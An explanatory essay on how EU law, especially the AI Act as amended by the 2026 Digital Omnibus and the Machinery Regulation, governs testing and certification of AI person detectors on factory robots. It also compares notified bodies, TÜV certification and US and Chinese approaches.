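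Robustness under Article 15 means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Back-up and fail-safe plans, such as a motion detector that also stops the arm, can contribute to it. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must limit the risk that the system's own output distorts its later training.

The cybersecurity part is more specific than anything in the Machinery Regulation. It covers attacks that manipulate the training data or a pre-trained network, inputs designed to make the network err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. A deceptive jacket is clearly an input of this kind, designed to make the network err. Providers must take measures against these attacks and flaws where appropriate.

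A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. Encrypting the camera connection and fixing vulnerabilities promptly do not make a network recognise someone in a printed jacket, so an assessor should check which of the attacks in Article 15 the declaration addresses.

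### What changed in July 2026

Under the original plan, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would both have applied directly to an AI person detector. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it took effect on July 27, 2026.

It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For Section A products, such as medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. For Section B products, they reach the maker through the law for that sector. Article 15 will therefore not bind the maker of a factory detector directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. These acts must apply by August 2, 2028, and must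 reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

| Part of the AI Act | Subject | What it could mean for the factory cell |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | A list of hazards that grows as testers find new triggering conditions |
| Article 10 | Data | Enough images of fire suits and crouching workers |
| Articles 11, 12 and 19 | Documentation and logs | A record of what the detector reported and when |
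| Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions and human oversight | A clear statement of whom the detector tends to miss |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Miss rates, degraded images, attack trials |
| Article 17 | Quality management | Controlled retraining and release of new versions |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring and serious incidents | Following up misses in customers' factories and reporting injuries |

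Together these cover most of the tests a person detector needs. How strictly they do so depends on acts the Commission still has to adopt. The Parliament or the Council can block each act within two months, or four if they extend the period.

Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers may use those written for the AI Act. A detector that complies with them counts as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This helps only once those standards are available, and the European Union cites their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, possibly about a year and a half, makers will have to meet the general requirements of Annex III with few recognised methods for showing that a network does so.

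The Omnibus also amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A safety component is still one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The new wording adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to the preamble, the provider determines this purpose, and systems meant solely for assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience have no safety function.

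A detector sold to stop a robot arm when a person is in its way is a safety component on any reading of the definition. A network that slows the arm early, so that a laser scanner has to stop it less often, is harder to classify because the maker can say its purpose is efficiency. But if the distance at which the scanner stops the arm is safe only when the arm has already slowed, a miss by the network endangers the worker. The second half of the definition, about failures that endanger people, seems to cover this use even though the preamble is meant to narrow the term. Assessors should consider how the factory uses the network as well as how the maker describes it.

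The delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Under that article, the AI must be a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the product must require third-party assessment. The argument over frozen networks could therefore also determine whether the new AI requirements apply to a robot with a built-in detector.

The Omnibus also lets member states allow trials of high-risk AI in Section B products under real conditions, specifically to check compliance with Articles 8 to 15. Member states must first set up a framework for such trials and notify the Commission. A supervised field trial of a person detector seems a natural use of this provision.

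### The unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected to removing machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act, and used a forklift to illustrate the danger to workers. Forklifts move among people on foot, and a camera that recognises pedestrians may warn the driver, slow the truck or stop it. A maker that describes the camera as driver assistance can argue that it has no safety function under the new definition, even though drivers may come to rely on it and look over their shoulders less often.

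Defenders of the change reply that it ends duplication without removing protection. EUROGIP lists vision systems that detect humans among the affected devices and explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The change is meant to reorganise the obligations, and the Machinery Regulation's essential requirements still apply in full.

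The reply is convincing on duplication, because assessing the same detector twice under different rules could easily cost more without finding more misses. It is less convincing as a guarantee that workers lose nothing, since nobody can compare the old protection with delegated acts that do not exist yet. EUROGIP itself says that the effect depends on what those acts contain. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, adds that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

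The list of what the delegated acts must reflect omits at least one protection. Article 26 of the AI Act obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. This duty no longer applies to AI in machinery. The practical loss may be small, because older EU law on health and safety at work still requires employers to consult workers when introducing new technology. But an explicit duty to tell forklift drivers and warehouse staff that a neural network is used to detect them would have been useful, because they are most likely to notice which people it misses.

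Under the AI Act's original timetable, all its rules would have applied by August 2, 2027. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products by a year, including products in Section A, so machinery would have faced the same delay if it had stayed in that section.

### Who does the testing

Manufacturers do most of the testing. They have the network, the training data and the test cells, and only they can run millions of recorded encounters through each new version. Under the Machinery Regulation, they also sign the declaration of conformity and remain responsible for the product, even when an outside body has examined it.

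A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under a particular EU law. For products in Part A, the maker can choose between three procedures:

| Procedure | What the notified body does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination, followed by the maker's own production control | Examines the documents and a specimen of the product | A detector made in series |
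| Full quality assurance | Approves and audits the maker's quality system | A maker with many products and frequent new versions |
| Unit verification | Examines the individual product | A robot cell built once for one factory |

With a type examination, the maker has to tell the notified body about changes that could affect conformity, including retraining. A maker who retrains every month would need a new examination nearly every month, so it has good reason to bundle updates or choose full quality assurance. Under full quality assurance, the notified body audits the maker's quality system, which is faster, but the maker alone tests most versions before release. For a neural network with a safety function, the auditor should at least insist on a fixed final test and check which people each version misses that the previous one detected.

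A notified body cannot observe 12 million encounters, so it has to rely largely on the maker's evidence and check it selectively, for instance by staging encounters with clothing the maker did not choose. Test images that the maker has never seen would be even more valuable, but the body would have to keep replacing them as makers learned what they contained.

Test laboratories take specific measurements for manufacturers or notified bodies, such as how long the whole chain takes to stop the arm or at what light level the detector fails. Their reports are reliable, but only for the tests the client ordered. If those tests used only upright dummies, the report doesn't show whether the detector recognises people in other postures.

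Assessors need to understand both machines and neural networks. For Section A products, the AI Act now has a list of codes for what each notified body is competent to assess, including one for AI that processes images and video. The list has no code for AI in machinery because machinery is no longer in Section A. A body that examines a person detector must instead meet the competence requirements of the Machinery Regulation, so factories and manufacturers would benefit from asking the body about its experience with image recognition.

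After installation, the employer also has to confirm that conditions in the factory lie within those the maker stated, and repeat the relevant tests when the factory's conditions change. A notified body may have approved the detector for a typical hall, but the employer knows how its own site differs, for example that the night shift wears different overalls.

### The joint TÜV programme

The TÜV organisations, large German testing companies that also act as notified bodies, will offer a joint AI certification programme from 2027. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a press release from their association, TÜV-Verband, dated November 26, 2026, names three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege (*Pflege* means "care").

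Customers can choose among three certifications. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes what each one involves:

| Certification | What TÜV checks |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements, for AI outside the high-risk area |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a specific use and how the provider limits them, from documents and visits |
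| AI Assurance | In addition, tests of selected properties, such as resistance to unexpected inputs |

Of the three, only AI Assurance would come close to the tests a person detector needs, because the other two do not test the network's behaviour. Much still depends on which properties the customer and the tester select. Testing resistance to unexpected inputs could mean using a few hundred images with added noise, or running a month of trials with unusual clothing and printed patterns.

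The programme is voluntary and serves many kinds of AI, so its certificate does not replace a conformity assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The pilots will influence the final criteria, but a police force and a care application raise different problems from a robot arm that has to stop within a fraction of a second. Makers of safety components will have to check whether the criteria include a requirement as specific as a miss rate per encounter.

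TÜV supports its case for the programme with a representative survey of 1,009 people. Hesse reports that 55% would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, while only 6% would most trust the makers. The organisations that commissioned the survey sell such tests, but the result is plausible and matches the reasons for separating developers from testers. However, public trust is no evidence that a particular test finds the dangerous misses.

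A competitor, TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), worked with the Johannes Kepler University Linz and other partners to develop an audit catalogue designed more directly for safety-critical uses. It contains criteria that an auditor can check, covering secure software development, the "functional trustworthiness" of the trained system, and ethics and data protection.

### What a certificate says about detection

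Camera systems with functional safety certificates have been on sale for years. Pilz's SafetyEYE used three cameras to monitor three-dimensional zones around a machine, for functions up to Performance Level d. SICK's safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, reaches Performance Level c. Both respond to objects in a protected zone without needing to recognise them as people, so their certificates are no precedent for a network that stops the arm when it detects a worker but not when it detects a vehicle.

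When the maker of an AI person detector advertises a certificate, the buyer needs to know what the assessor examined. The same Performance Level can refer to quite different things:

| What the assessor examined | What the certificate supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, cameras and self-tests | Hardware faults rarely leave people unprotected | Misses by a network that works as built |
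| Software development | The code does what its specification says | Whether the training images were adequate |
| A conventional sensor beside the network | The arm stops when that sensor detects something | Whether the network detects anyone the sensor does not |
| Detection by the network in a stated domain | Misses stay below a stated limit there | Other conditions and later versions |

Only the last row covers the network's detection performance. Suppose a detector's hardware is correctly certified to level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, but its network misses one encounter in 1,000. At ten encounters an hour, the network misses somebody about every 100 hours, 10,000 times as often as the limit for level d.

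A useful certificate therefore states the safety function in full, for example "stops the arm within 0.3 seconds when a person crosses the separation distance". It also gives the version of the network, the operating domain, the number of encounters used to calculate the miss rate and the results for difficult groups. If the certificate refers to a test report for these details, the buyer should ask for the report, because the certificate alone does not show how often the detector misses people.

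### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's independent assessment of machines before sale. Federal workplace rules require employers to guard dangerous machines, and voluntary industry standards describe how. One exception is a 1988 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which allowed sensors to start a mechanical press automatically once the operator's hands were clear, provided that an approved outside organisation validated the system. In a 2004 review, OSHA found that nobody had used the rule, because no organisation had come forward to do the validation. The EU's approach likewise depends on having enough notified bodies that understand AI.

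In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars. The government can then buy cars, test them against rules such as the pending one on automatic braking for pedestrians, and order a recall. In the EU, an authority must approve a new type of car before sale, based on tests by a recognised technical service. China also requires certification before sale, with tests in designated laboratories. All three systems could miss a weakness in pedestrian detection that the prescribed tests do not cover, but American regulators are also more likely to discover only after a car has been sold that it fails the prescribed tests.

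China has adopted ISO 13849-1 for machine controls as GB/T 16855.1, a recommended national standard. A manufacturer that sells robots in all three markets can therefore use much the same analysis of hardware faults in each, but it cannot yet use a common analysis of the network's missed detections.
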